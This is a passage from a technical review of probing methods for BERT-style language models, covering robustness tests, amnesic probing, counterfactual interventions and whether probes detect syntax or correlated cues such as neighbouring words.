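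Labels for the passive are probably better than this. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) reports that only ten of 500 checked sentences that a parser-based filter had labelled as passive were mislabelled. The filter missed 4.9% of the passives in another check. It also put unclear sentences into a separate category, which improves the labels but leaves a probe with mostly clear-cut examples.

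Definitions of the passive also differ. The filter looks for a passive auxiliary or a passive subject. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) uses PassivePy, which also counts reduced relative clauses, such as "considered by the committee" in "The secretary (who was) considered by the committee", an example from *A Dynamic Network Approach to the Study of Syntax*. Without "who was", the clause has neither an auxiliary nor a subject, so the filter would presumably not count it. Probes trained on the two sets of labels would learn slightly different features, so an explanation that mentions "the passive" should specify which definition it uses.

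### What to test

Premises 3 and 4 indicate which changes matter. The voice stays the same in every test below except the last.

| What changes | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The proposal was written" becomes "The proposal was drafted" | Still "passive" |
| Text source | Workplace chat instead of news reports | Right for passives and actives in both |
| Language | "La proposition a été rejetée", if the classifier handles French | "Passive" |
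| Training run | The same classifier, trained again with different random choices | Same output for the same sentence |
| Fine-tuning | The classifier's vectors instead of the original BERT's | Same output for the same sentence |
| Voice | "The auditors wrote the proposal" | Changes to "active" |

Fine-tuning or retraining changes the vectors, so the researcher may have to train a new probe and compare the results. Rewording a sentence needs care because a new word can alter its structure. La Malfa and colleagues replace words only with others of the same part of speech, which is meant to keep the syntax intact. They argue that any mistakes the probe then makes are due to a lack of robustness in the representation. This argument holds only if the probe is not at fault.

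The reverse test, in which the voice changes, is necessary because a probe that always outputs "passive" would pass all the other tests on passive sentences. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, ran a test of this kind on expressions such as "day to day" and "face to face". They first trained linear probes to distinguish these from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic", using BERT's vector for "to". No noun appeared in both the training and the test sentences. The probes were over 90% accurate by layer 5, compared with about 68% for a classifier given only fixed vectors for the nouns.

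Then, without retraining the probes, they scrambled the test expressions. "Go room to room" became "Go to room room" or "Go room room to", for example. The probes should have rejected every scrambled expression. In layers 1 to 3, the probes often accepted them, which suggests that they were relying on the words and not on the pattern. In later layers, the probes mostly rejected them, and did best at layer 9. This is good evidence that the later layers encode more than the words. It would be stronger if the scrambled versions were grammatical, since a probe that rejects anything unusual would also pass. Changing a sentence from passive to active avoids this problem because both versions are normal English.

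In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, several times to distinguish opinion pieces from news, changing only the random seed. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but the explanations of their predictions varied. These explanations came from a method that scores how much each word contributed to a prediction, not from probes. Still, if the words that matter depend on the seed, the linguistic features that matter may well depend on it too.

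### Robust probes, embeddings and classifiers

When an output changes for no good reason, the probe, the embeddings or the classifier may be at fault. A probe is robust if, once trained, it still gives the right output on changed texts. Embeddings are robust if the vectors of the changed texts still distinguish passives from actives in the same way, whatever probe the researcher uses. A classifier is robust if its own labels, such as "hard to read", stay correct.

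*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests the embeddings separately from the probe by training new probes on the changed texts. The paper covers ten large language models but not BERT, and its probes predict whether a statement is true, which is not a linguistic feature. The changes included typos, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, the probes for one Llama model scored at least 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, even with the new probes, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are brittle.

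Haller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for negated statements. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. New non-linear probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, so Haller and colleagues blame the old probes and not the embeddings. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes instead that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. It counts a probe as successful if the probe does better than chance on negated statements, which is much too low a standard for a probe meant to explain decisions.

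Training a new probe can also mislead. In the invented example, a new probe trained on the chat could learn the opposite rule, "passive if there is no form of 'be'", and score 80%. Someone who compares this with 92.5% on the news might conclude that the embeddings encode the passive fairly robustly, when both probes detect only "be". A single probe for both kinds of text would reveal the problem, because predicting the passive from "be" alone is right for only 1,125 of the 2,000 sentences, or 56%. A new probe's failure is therefore stronger evidence against robust embeddings than its success is for them.

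Haller and colleagues also found that the probes' scores fell about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly as on the full set. But the model had answered the questions in their original wording, so this doesn't show whether its answers would have stayed correct after the changes. In the editor's case, the researcher should run the probe and the classifier on the same reworded sentences. If replacing "written" with "drafted" changes the probe's output to "active" but the classifier still marks the sentence as hard to read, then either the probe has misidentified the voice or other features are enough for the classifier to keep its label.

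The explanation depends most directly on the probe's robustness, because the probe supplies the evidence. Testing the embeddings helps determine whether a better probe would solve the problem.

### In what sense robustness comes first

A critic can object that a classifier may rely on a fragile encoding, such as one that works for news reports but not for chat messages. A probe-based explanation can therefore be true even if the encoding is not robust.

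This objection is correct, but the researcher still needs evidence that the probe's output tracks the voice in the kind of text the sentence comes from. Only testing the probe on such texts can provide it. If the probe fails the test on chat messages, the researcher should limit the explanation to news reports, but doesn't necessarily have to give it up.

A related objection is that explaining one decision doesn't require a probe that works everywhere. Harding's account partly supports this, because it defines the information in a model's vectors relative to the inputs of a particular task. For Harding, a probe's success on unseen inputs from that task shows that the correlation is not just a coincidence. *Representation in large language models* replies that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general, so they explain less. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*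 (2024) requires representations of belief to be uniform across domains, but treats uniformity as a matter of degree.

Harding's position seems reasonable for the editor's sentence, since explaining a decision about an English sentence doesn't require testing the probe on French. But even a narrow explanation needs some of the tests. The labelled sample should come from the texts that the classifier handles, which is not true of many probing datasets. The word "because" also implies something about what would have happened if the sentence had been active, so the probe should at least pass the tests of wording and voice.

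Whether to test several training runs also depends on what the explanation covers. Bogaert and colleagues say that describing how much explanations vary between equally accurate models is necessary to explain their decisions, because otherwise the choice of one explanation over another could be arbitrary. This is convincing for a claim about how BERT classifiers in general recognise opinion pieces, but less so for a claim about one classifier, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways and each can have its own correct explanation. Belinkov notes a similar limit in probing research, where some researchers accept that their conclusions apply only to the trained models they examined.

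Robustness tests are also useful for screening probes before experiments on the classifier's internal vectors. The tests often take less work than those experiments, and a probe that fails on the relevant texts is a poor starting point for them. But if researchers discard every feature that fails a test, they might discard one that the classifier depends on even though its encoding is fragile.

The argument from premises 1 to 5 best supports requiring evidence from anyone who relies on a probe to explain a classifier's decisions. They must show that the probe's output tracks the feature across the texts and models that the explanation covers. The requirement doesn't apply to someone who has other evidence, such as a record of how often the classifier stops marking sentences as hard to read when many passive sentences are rewritten as active ones.

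## The view that only use by the classifier matters

Supporters of this view treat an explanation of a classifier as a claim about what changes its output, so they want every explanation backed by evidence of such changes. For example, researchers can rewrite passive sentences as active ones and record how the classifier's labels change, without training a probe. A probe's score doesn't support a claim about what changes the output, however many robustness tests the probe has passed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* even excludes probing on its own from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output.

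The last layer of a BERT classifier shows why robust encoding is neither sufficient nor necessary for use. With two labels, the choice between them depends on u · C, where C is the CLS vector and u is the difference between the two rows of the weight matrix W. The output is "hard to read" if u · C is above zero. Suppose that a probe detects passives along a direction v, scaled to length 1. C then splits into a part along v and a remainder r, which gives

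u · C = (u · v)(v · C) + u · r

Here v · C is what the probe measures, and u · v is the weight the classification layer gives it. If u and v are at right angles, u · v is zero and this encoding of the voice has no effect on the output, however robust it is. If u · v is large, the encoding affects the output even if it tracks the voice only in news reports.

At earlier layers, the output is not such a simple sum of the vectors, because the rest of BERT still has to process them, so researchers have to change the vectors and see what happens to the output. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it to make predictions, and "spurious" if a probe can extract the feature from it but the model may not use it. They hold that a model can only use a feature that is extractable, but that many extractable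 features could go unused.

### Features that cannot help the classifier

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can recover features that were useless to a classifier in training. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because the tense never varies in these pairs, a classifier trained on them can't use it to tell the labels apart. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and the other with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on ordinary samples of equal size.

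They then froze the classifiers and trained probes on the sentence vectors. The table gives the probes' accuracy for a network that averages its vectors over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Feature | Pre-trained word vectors, feature varies | Pre-trained, feature constant | Random word vectors, feature varies | Random, feature constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
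| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

With pre-trained word vectors, the probes recovered tense almost equally well whether or not it had varied in training. Across all four networks and three features, holding the feature constant never lowered a probe's score by more than 2.6 points. The restriction didn't make the classifiers less accurate either. On test pairs in the past tense, the averaging network got 65.1% right after training on past-tense pairs and 63.5% after training on ordinary ones. The probes can't have succeeded by memorising words, because the target words in their test sentences did not occur in their training sentences.

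The restriction was imperfect because the parser-based rules that selected the sentences agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time, and they fixed the tense of only the main verb, so other verbs could still vary. But if the classifiers encoded tense because it was useful, making it nearly useless should have lowered the scores noticeably, and it didn't.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained on large amounts of text before the experiment. When the averaging network instead started with random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe on a classifier may therefore detect information from pre-training rather than what the classifier learned for its task. Even with random word vectors, the scores stayed above 50% and were about the same whether or not the feature had varied.

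The last experiment used an artificial task with pairs of strings made of the letters a and b. The second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c into a random half of the strings, where it could not help with the task. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a separately trained classifier could tell from the network's vectors, with about 90% accuracy, whether a string contained a c. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but encoded less about the c. The researchers also tried to train the network to discard this information, but the c remained detectable at least 94% of the time at every setting they tested.

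None of these models was BERT. One, CBOW, adds up the word vectors of a sentence, and the others were BiLSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. The same could easily happen in BERT, which has much more pre-training and large vectors, but these experiments don't show that it does. They also don't show that ordinary classifiers ignore tense, only that we should expect a good probe score whether or not the classifiers use it. There is some evidence that extraction and use are connected. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to be consistent with a feature when it was easy to extract, as measured by description length.

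### Removing a feature from BERT's vectors

Amnesic probing directly tests whether a model uses a feature, by deleting the feature from the model's vectors and measuring how much worse the model performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the method to the original BERT, whose task is to predict words.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from BERT's vectors.
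2. Remove the probe's direction from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Continue until a new probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of BERT and compare its predictions with the original ones.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and see whether this does less damage.
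6. Add the correct labels of the feature to the altered vectors, retrain the layers after them, and see whether accuracy recovers.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a probe with a single direction v, step 2 replaces each vector h with

h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then v · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product v · h′ is 0, as it is for every other altered vector, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. One round is rarely enough because other directions usually carry some of the same information. INLP also removes only what a linear probe can detect. After 35 rounds of removing gender from word vectors, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered it 85% of the time.

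Elazar and colleagues altered the vectors of BERT's last layer. In the main experiment, the input included the words to be predicted, so accuracy before the change was 94%.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
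| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a feature that a probe can detect but BERT can do without. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them made word prediction very slightly better. The researchers suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and removing them from middle layers with the target words masked did make word prediction somewhat worse.

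Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across the six features between probe accuracy and the effect of removing a feature. Six features are too few to rule out a correlation, but *Probing via Prompting* reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2 when the components that mattered most for each feature were removed.

Removing coarse part-of-speech information also affected some words much more than others. With the target words masked, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". The explanation that a model "uses parts of speech" may therefore be true for some words and nearly false for others.

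The figures for dependency labels are much less informative. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than INLP for both dependency labels and fine parts of speech. By the method's own standard, the results were no longer evidence that BERT used either feature.

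They then tried more precise methods. Mean projection, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had tested on gender, takes the difference between the average vector of one class and the average of all the others, and removes one such direction per class, or 41 for dependency labels. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5%, whereas removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a feature, lowered it to 86.8%. So BERT seems to use dependency labels, or something closely related to them, but accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points rather than the 87 in the original study.

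### Changing a feature instead of removing it

Deleting a feature can hurt performance simply because it produces vectors that BERT never normally computes. A more informative test is to change the feature to its opposite and check whether the output changes as grammar predicts. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this for a complex feature, whether a word is inside a relative clause, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*.

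In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause and has to agree with "skater", so it should be "is". If BERT wrongly treated the verb as part of the clause, BERT should lean towards "are", which agrees with "officers".

The researchers used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The same words appeared on both sides. "Book", for example, is inside the clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, which makes it unlikely that the directions encoded singular and plural verb forms. They then replaced the vector for the missing verb with

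h⁺ = n + α Σ sᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is the part of the original vector along direction i, and n is what remains after removing all eight parts. Each sᵢ is +1 or −1, whichever makes the probe for that direction output "inside", and α, which they set to 4, controls the strength of the change. Choosing the opposite signs gives a vector that all eight probes classify as "outside".

In BERT-base, changing the vector to "inside" at layer 7 raised the probability of the wrong verb form by 14 percentage points, from about 8%. Changing it to "outside" had little effect overall because BERT was usually right already, but it lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points in sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong verb a higher probability. Merely damaging the vector would be unlikely to improve BERT's predictions. The changes had no significant effect where there was no grammatical reason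 to expect one, such as in sentences without a relative clause or with two plural nouns. Changing the vector along random directions did not produce this pattern.

Probes could detect relative clauses at every layer, but only changes in the middle layers, 5 to 8, had the predicted effect. Probe accuracy alone would have given no reason to single out those layers. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, although less strongly. This is evidence that the encoding is fairly general and that BERT uses it.

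An effect of 14 points still leaves most of BERT's behaviour unexplained. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a far larger effect with a simpler feature. They reversed the encoding of singular and plural subjects in all the vectors at layer 8. BERT predicted the right verb form 91.7% of the time before the change and the wrong form 84.6% of the time after it. The same kind of change had no effect on BERT's predictions of words other than nouns and verbs. Results were similar for 25 versions of BERT pre-trained from different random starting points. It remains unclear whether any complex feature controls an output this strongly.

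### The role of the probe in these experiments

All of these experiments rely on labelled examples, and most also rely on a probe, to decide which part of a vector to change. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that researchers also have to choose in advance which features to look for, as in ordinary probing. If the probe has learned a cue that is correlated with the feature, the experiment changes the encoding of that cue instead of the feature. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise caution about causal conclusions.

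Their controls might not reveal the mistake. If both the probe and the classifier respond only to forms of "be", removing the probe's direction would still lower the classifier's accuracy more than removing a random one. Adding the correct voice labels might then restore much of the lost accuracy, because passives usually contain a form of "be".

A probe can also miss an encoding that the model uses. In BERT's last three layers, Hao and Linzen at first found no effect on the verb, because they had trained their probes on the vector for the subject. When they trained probes on the vector for the verb and changed that vector instead, accuracy at the last layer fell to 7.6%. They caution that their method cannot prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs, although a single probe could detect number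 in both almost perfectly.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such changes work in BERT. They tried to change the number of the subject in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door" without changing the number of "keys". Completeness is how fully the subject's number changes, and selectivity is how little the other noun's number does. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability combines them:

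reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.46. The method that Ravfogel and colleagues used for relative clauses scored 1.00 and 0.72, giving a reliability of 0.83. That method was the best only in layers 10 to 12, and no method was reliable at every layer. Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion scores badly partly because its result has no counterpart in English, where a noun must be either singular or plural.

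Measuring any of this required further probes that could tell the subject's number from the other noun's. These probes were trained on sentences selected so that the two numbers were unrelated, the kind of precaution that supporters of robustness testing ask for. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) still uses separately trained probes to check its changes to newer models.

Supporters of the use view can reply that a precise prediction guards against being misled by a bad probe. Intervening with a probe that detected only the word "that" would be very unlikely to make BERT choose "are" in just the sentences where grammar predicts it. This reply is convincing for verb agreement, because grammar determines the correct output, but no comparable rule determines how the passive should affect a readability classifier. If an intervention changes the classifier's output, the editor knows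 that the classifier uses something along the probe's direction, but still needs evidence that it is the passive.

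## Do probes read the feature or cues that accompany it?

Researchers have tested whether probes rely on correlated cues by running them on sentences where those cues are missing or misleading. They have also examined which parts of a text affect a probe's output.

### Parse trees without meaning

Anyone who knows what chefs and onions are can guess the subject of "The chef chopped the onion" without looking at the word order. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested how much probes for parse trees rely on this kind of knowledge. They replaced words in the test sentences from a collection of parsed English web texts with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. "The committee reads the proposals" might become "The dreeve flons the blorfs". The articles and word endings still indicate the structure, but the meaning of the nouns and verbs no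 longer helps. Maudslay and Cotterell call these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

The probes were trained on 9,444 normal sentences and tested on parsing 1,398 test sentences, both in their normal form and with pseudowords. Each pseudoword had the same detailed part of speech as the word it replaced, such as plural noun, so both versions of a sentence had the same correct parse tree. A probe that had learned only syntax should have parsed both versions equally well.

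The study used two kinds of probe on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The perceptron probe learns to link the words of a sentence into the correct tree and is scored by UUAS, the share of true links it finds. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe was scored here by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree.

All the scores fell on the Jabberwocky sentences. The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points across the three models. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points more than with a baseline that combines fixed word vectors with information about each word's position. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over a simpler baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. That baseline ignores the words and returns the most common links for sentences of that length. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking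 each word to the next.

The probes evidently relied on something that pseudowords lack. But meaning can hardly explain BERT's remaining 20.4-point lead, since the test sentences had so little of it. The structural probe's results are harder to interpret because, even on normal sentences, a method that ignores every word came within 0.078 of BERT. This measure therefore leaves little room to show knowledge of syntax.

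Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about BERT because the probes may be at fault. The probes were trained on normal sentences, where meaning is a useful cue, so their training didn't discourage them from using it. A fairer test would also train them on Jabberwocky sentences, but the researchers didn't have enough pseudowords. BERT's tokenizer may also have made the results worse, because it splits unfamiliar words into pieces and the researchers gave the probe only the first piece's vector. An ending such as "-s" could therefore help only if self-attention had already mixed it into that vector.

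Testing probes on nonsense made of real words largely avoids this problem. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with other real words that occur in the same grammatical position. They trained probes on normal sentences, using a multilingual version of BERT, and measured how often the probes found a word's head. In English, the score was 74.2% on normal sentences and only 3.8 points lower on nonsense. The drop was similar in German, French and Russian and largest in Arabic, at 7.3 points. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) had already found that simple probes could detect phrase structure in nonsensical sentences.

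The small loss suggests that the strangeness of the pseudowords caused much of the drop in the Jabberwocky experiment, although the two studies used different probes and different versions of BERT. Arps and colleagues conclude that their probe learned syntax independently of meaning. That conclusion is a little too strong, because their replacement rule partly preserves one cue. A noun could replace a subject only if it had been a subject somewhere else, so a probe that had memorised each word's usual role would still have an advantage. The probes did worse when the researchers matched only the parts of speech. Losing the cue could explain this, but these sentences were probably also less grammatical.

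### Words that suggest the wrong answer

A stricter test uses words that suggest the wrong structure. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell subjects from objects, using BERT's vectors for 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary sentences. They then tested the probes on sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". The original and swapped sentences contain the same words, so a probe that relies on vocabulary must get one of them wrong.

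In BERT's higher layers, the probes labelled the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. In the early layers, they mostly labelled each noun with its usual role. The average score hides this difference because most nouns in real text play their usual role. If 90% of them do, and a probe gets 98% of these right but only 30% of the others, its overall accuracy is still 91%.

This is good evidence that probes trained on ordinary sentences can track a grammatical feature even when the vocabulary suggests the opposite. The choice of layer also matters, since an explanation based on an early layer could be wrong in exactly the sentences where grammar and vocabulary conflict. But the experiment doesn't rule out every cue, because "onion" comes directly before "chopped" after the swap, so a probe that labels any noun before a verb as a subject would also pass.

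### Neighbouring words

BERT's vectors contain enough information for a cue of this kind. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) gave a probe the vector of a single token and trained it to predict a nearby word from 8,282 possibilities. It predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3, and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. At best, its accuracy was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. At layer 0, before BERT mixes in any context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

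A probe could learn a grammatical task from the information about neighbouring words in BERT's embeddings, even if BERT had computed no grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that the usual checks can't reject it. Control tasks, for example, measure how well a probe memorises single words, not whether it uses their neighbours. Comparing BERT with fixed word vectors doesn't help either, because fixed vectors contain no information about a word's neighbours in the sentence.

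The hypothesis also gives another explanation for why Tenney and colleagues found parts of speech in earlier layers than dependency relations and semantic roles. A word and its direct neighbours usually determine its part of speech, and the early layers encode those words most exactly. Identifying relations between distant words requires wider context, which is easiest to recover from the middle layers.

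Kunz and Kuhlmann show what information a probe could use, but not whether the probe uses it. Their figures also limit the hypothesis, since information about exact words fades quickly with distance. In the example sentence about the buried proposal, "proposal" is seven places from "written", so the vector for "written" probably contains little information that identifies "proposal". An edge probe receives the vectors of both words, but it would still have to infer from two sets of neighbours that one word is the subject of the other.

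*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tested more directly whether nearby words mislead probes. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject is "mouse", but "cat" is next to the verb. The probes, trained on ordinary web text, tended to link "moves" to both nouns. They made more mistakes when the two nouns agreed in number, so that either could grammatically have been the subject. The problem was milder with BERT than with Mistral and Llama 2, in which each token's vector depends only on the text before it. Accuracy also fell when adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words reduced it by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

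The predictability of the words made almost no difference, which fits the small losses on nonsense made of real words. The study attributes the preference for nearby words partly to the training data, in which most links connect adjacent words. It adds that the language models may also encode some structures imperfectly. The preference for nearby words is a danger in the editor's sentence, where "buried" stands directly before "was" but belongs to a different clause, so a probe that links them could find a passive in the wrong place.

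### Test items that also occur in the training data

Another shortcut is to memorise labels from the training data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 edge probing datasets and found that many test items also appear in the training data. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can repeat that label in the test and be correct.

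The researchers removed the items that a probe could answer in this way and compared BERT with a copy of BERT with random weights. The table shows some of their results with a linear probe.

| Task | Answerable from memory | BERT on the remaining items | Random copy on the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (web text) | 89.7% | 79.7% | 25.9% |
| Type of name | 70.5% | 88.0% | 35.8% |
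| Dependency label (web text) | 38.0% | 69.4% | 32.6% |
| Semantic role | 32.1% | 67.8% | 44.5% |
| Whether two words are linked (web text) | 42.4% | 66.5% | 62.7% |

These results support both critics and defenders of probing. Probes did worse on most datasets after repeated items were removed, so the usual scores are too high. But the random copy lost more accuracy than BERT did on 11 of the 17 datasets. On parts of speech in web text, its accuracy fell by 59% of its original value, compared with 16% for BERT. Critics of probing have often pointed out that random networks score nearly as well as trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute much of this to repeated items, and argue that a simple probe on cleaner data can distinguish trained networks from random ones without measures such as description length.

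The last row is an important exception. BERT was less than four points ahead at deciding whether two words are linked, which is the task closest to recovering the parse tree. With a small neural network as the probe, BERT led by 79.3% to 72.7%. These figures may understate what BERT encodes, because the researchers used its last layer, whereas Hewitt and Manning got their best trees from middle layers. Removing repeated items also leaves in place cues such as a noun's usual role or its distance from the verb.

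### Which tokens the probe relies on

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, looked for the tokens that carry the signal. They used several of the tasks that Conneau and colleagues had designed for whole sentences. The probe received h̄, the average of a sentence's token vectors at one layer of BERT. For each token i they calculated

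score(i) = (∂p/∂h̄) · hᵢ

where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label and hᵢ is the token's vector. The derivative ∂p/∂h̄ indicates how p responds to a small change in each number of the average. A token therefore gets a high score if its vector points in a direction that makes the correct label more probable.

For tense, the most important tokens included "-s" and "-ed", which the tokenizer had split off from longer words. For whether the object was singular or plural, they included "a", "an" and the plural "-s". For sentence length, the full stop and the separator at the end mattered most in the higher layers.

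Whether these tokens are cues or part of the feature depends on where they occur. An "-ed" on the main verb marks the tense that the probe should detect, but on another verb it is only a cue. An "a" shows that the object is singular only when it comes before the object. A probe can easily confuse such cases when the vectors are averaged, because the average doesn't separately record which word each ending or article belongs to. BERT can still supply some of this information, since the vector for "-s" in its higher layers differs clearly between plural nouns and present-tense verbs.

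A probe's high score on a word can reflect the word's context as well as the word itself. In one task, the probe had to recognise sentences in which two clauses had been swapped, such as "I cut myself and the glass broke". "And" and "but" had some of the highest scores. These words are the same in either order, so the useful information must come from the context that BERT has mixed into their vectors.

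Mohebbi and colleagues also trained probes on only 10% of the data and found similar scores, with average correlations between 0.60 and 0.84 depending on the task. They take this as proof that BERT's vectors encode the knowledge and that the probe plays no major role, but the result doesn't prove this because a frequent and reliable cue is also easy to learn from 10% of the data. The method is more useful for finding suspicious tokens, which researchers can remove or change. For instance, if a probe for the passive relied mostly on "was", it would be worth checking more active sentences that contain "was".

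### Probes trained on the wrong examples

*Probing the Probes* measures how far correlated cues alone can take a probe. The model was ResNet50, a network that classifies images, and the probes detected 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. The researchers made a deliberately misaligned probe for each object:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Collect images without a horse that this probe wrongly labels "horse". Many of them may show pastures, for example.
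3. Train a second probe to distinguish these images from other images without a horse.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of them with a horse.

The second probe was never given a real horse as a positive example, so it can only learn things that tend to accompany horses or look like them. Averaged over all the objects, probes trained this way were still 74% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for each object also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By comparison, the similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, was 0.44.

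The study proposes three ways of measuring whether a probe is aligned with its concept. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on images whose background has been replaced at random. For the ordinary probes it was 55%, compared with 83% on unaltered images in the same experiment. The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the object that comes from the area it occupies, and was only 0.16. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe responds to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image:

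R = 1 − mean of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in the model's vector. R is 1 if the change has no effect on the probe and 0 if the vector changes only along the probe's direction. The ordinary probes had an R of at least 0.94 on every change tested, even though their hard accuracy was close to guessing. A high robustness score is therefore weak evidence of alignment. In a space with many dimensions, most changes are nearly at right angles to any given direction, so R is usually high.

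These figures don't carry over to BERT. Each image probe had only 100 training examples, and the vectors had so many dimensions that the probe could always separate those examples perfectly, so it could easily learn accidental patterns. Random backgrounds also produce unusual images, which may explain some of the lost accuracy, as with pseudowords. But the procedure is easy to adapt. The researcher in the editor's case could collect active sentences that the probe mislabels as passive, such as "We are rewriting the proposal tonight", and train a second probe to tell them from other actives. If the second probe recognised real passives almost as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that it detects the passive.

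### When cue and feature go together

Defenders of probing can reply that correlated cues are part of language. Subjects tend to be animate because, as *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) explains, speakers tend to choose as the subject whatever is sentient, moves or causes the event. A model that predicts words should use this pattern, and it may be right to represent animacy and subjecthood together. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite experiments in which people successfully guessed which of two nouns was the subject without knowing the word order. They also point out that the words in artificial nonsense would almost never occur together, so a failure on it may reveal little about normal text.

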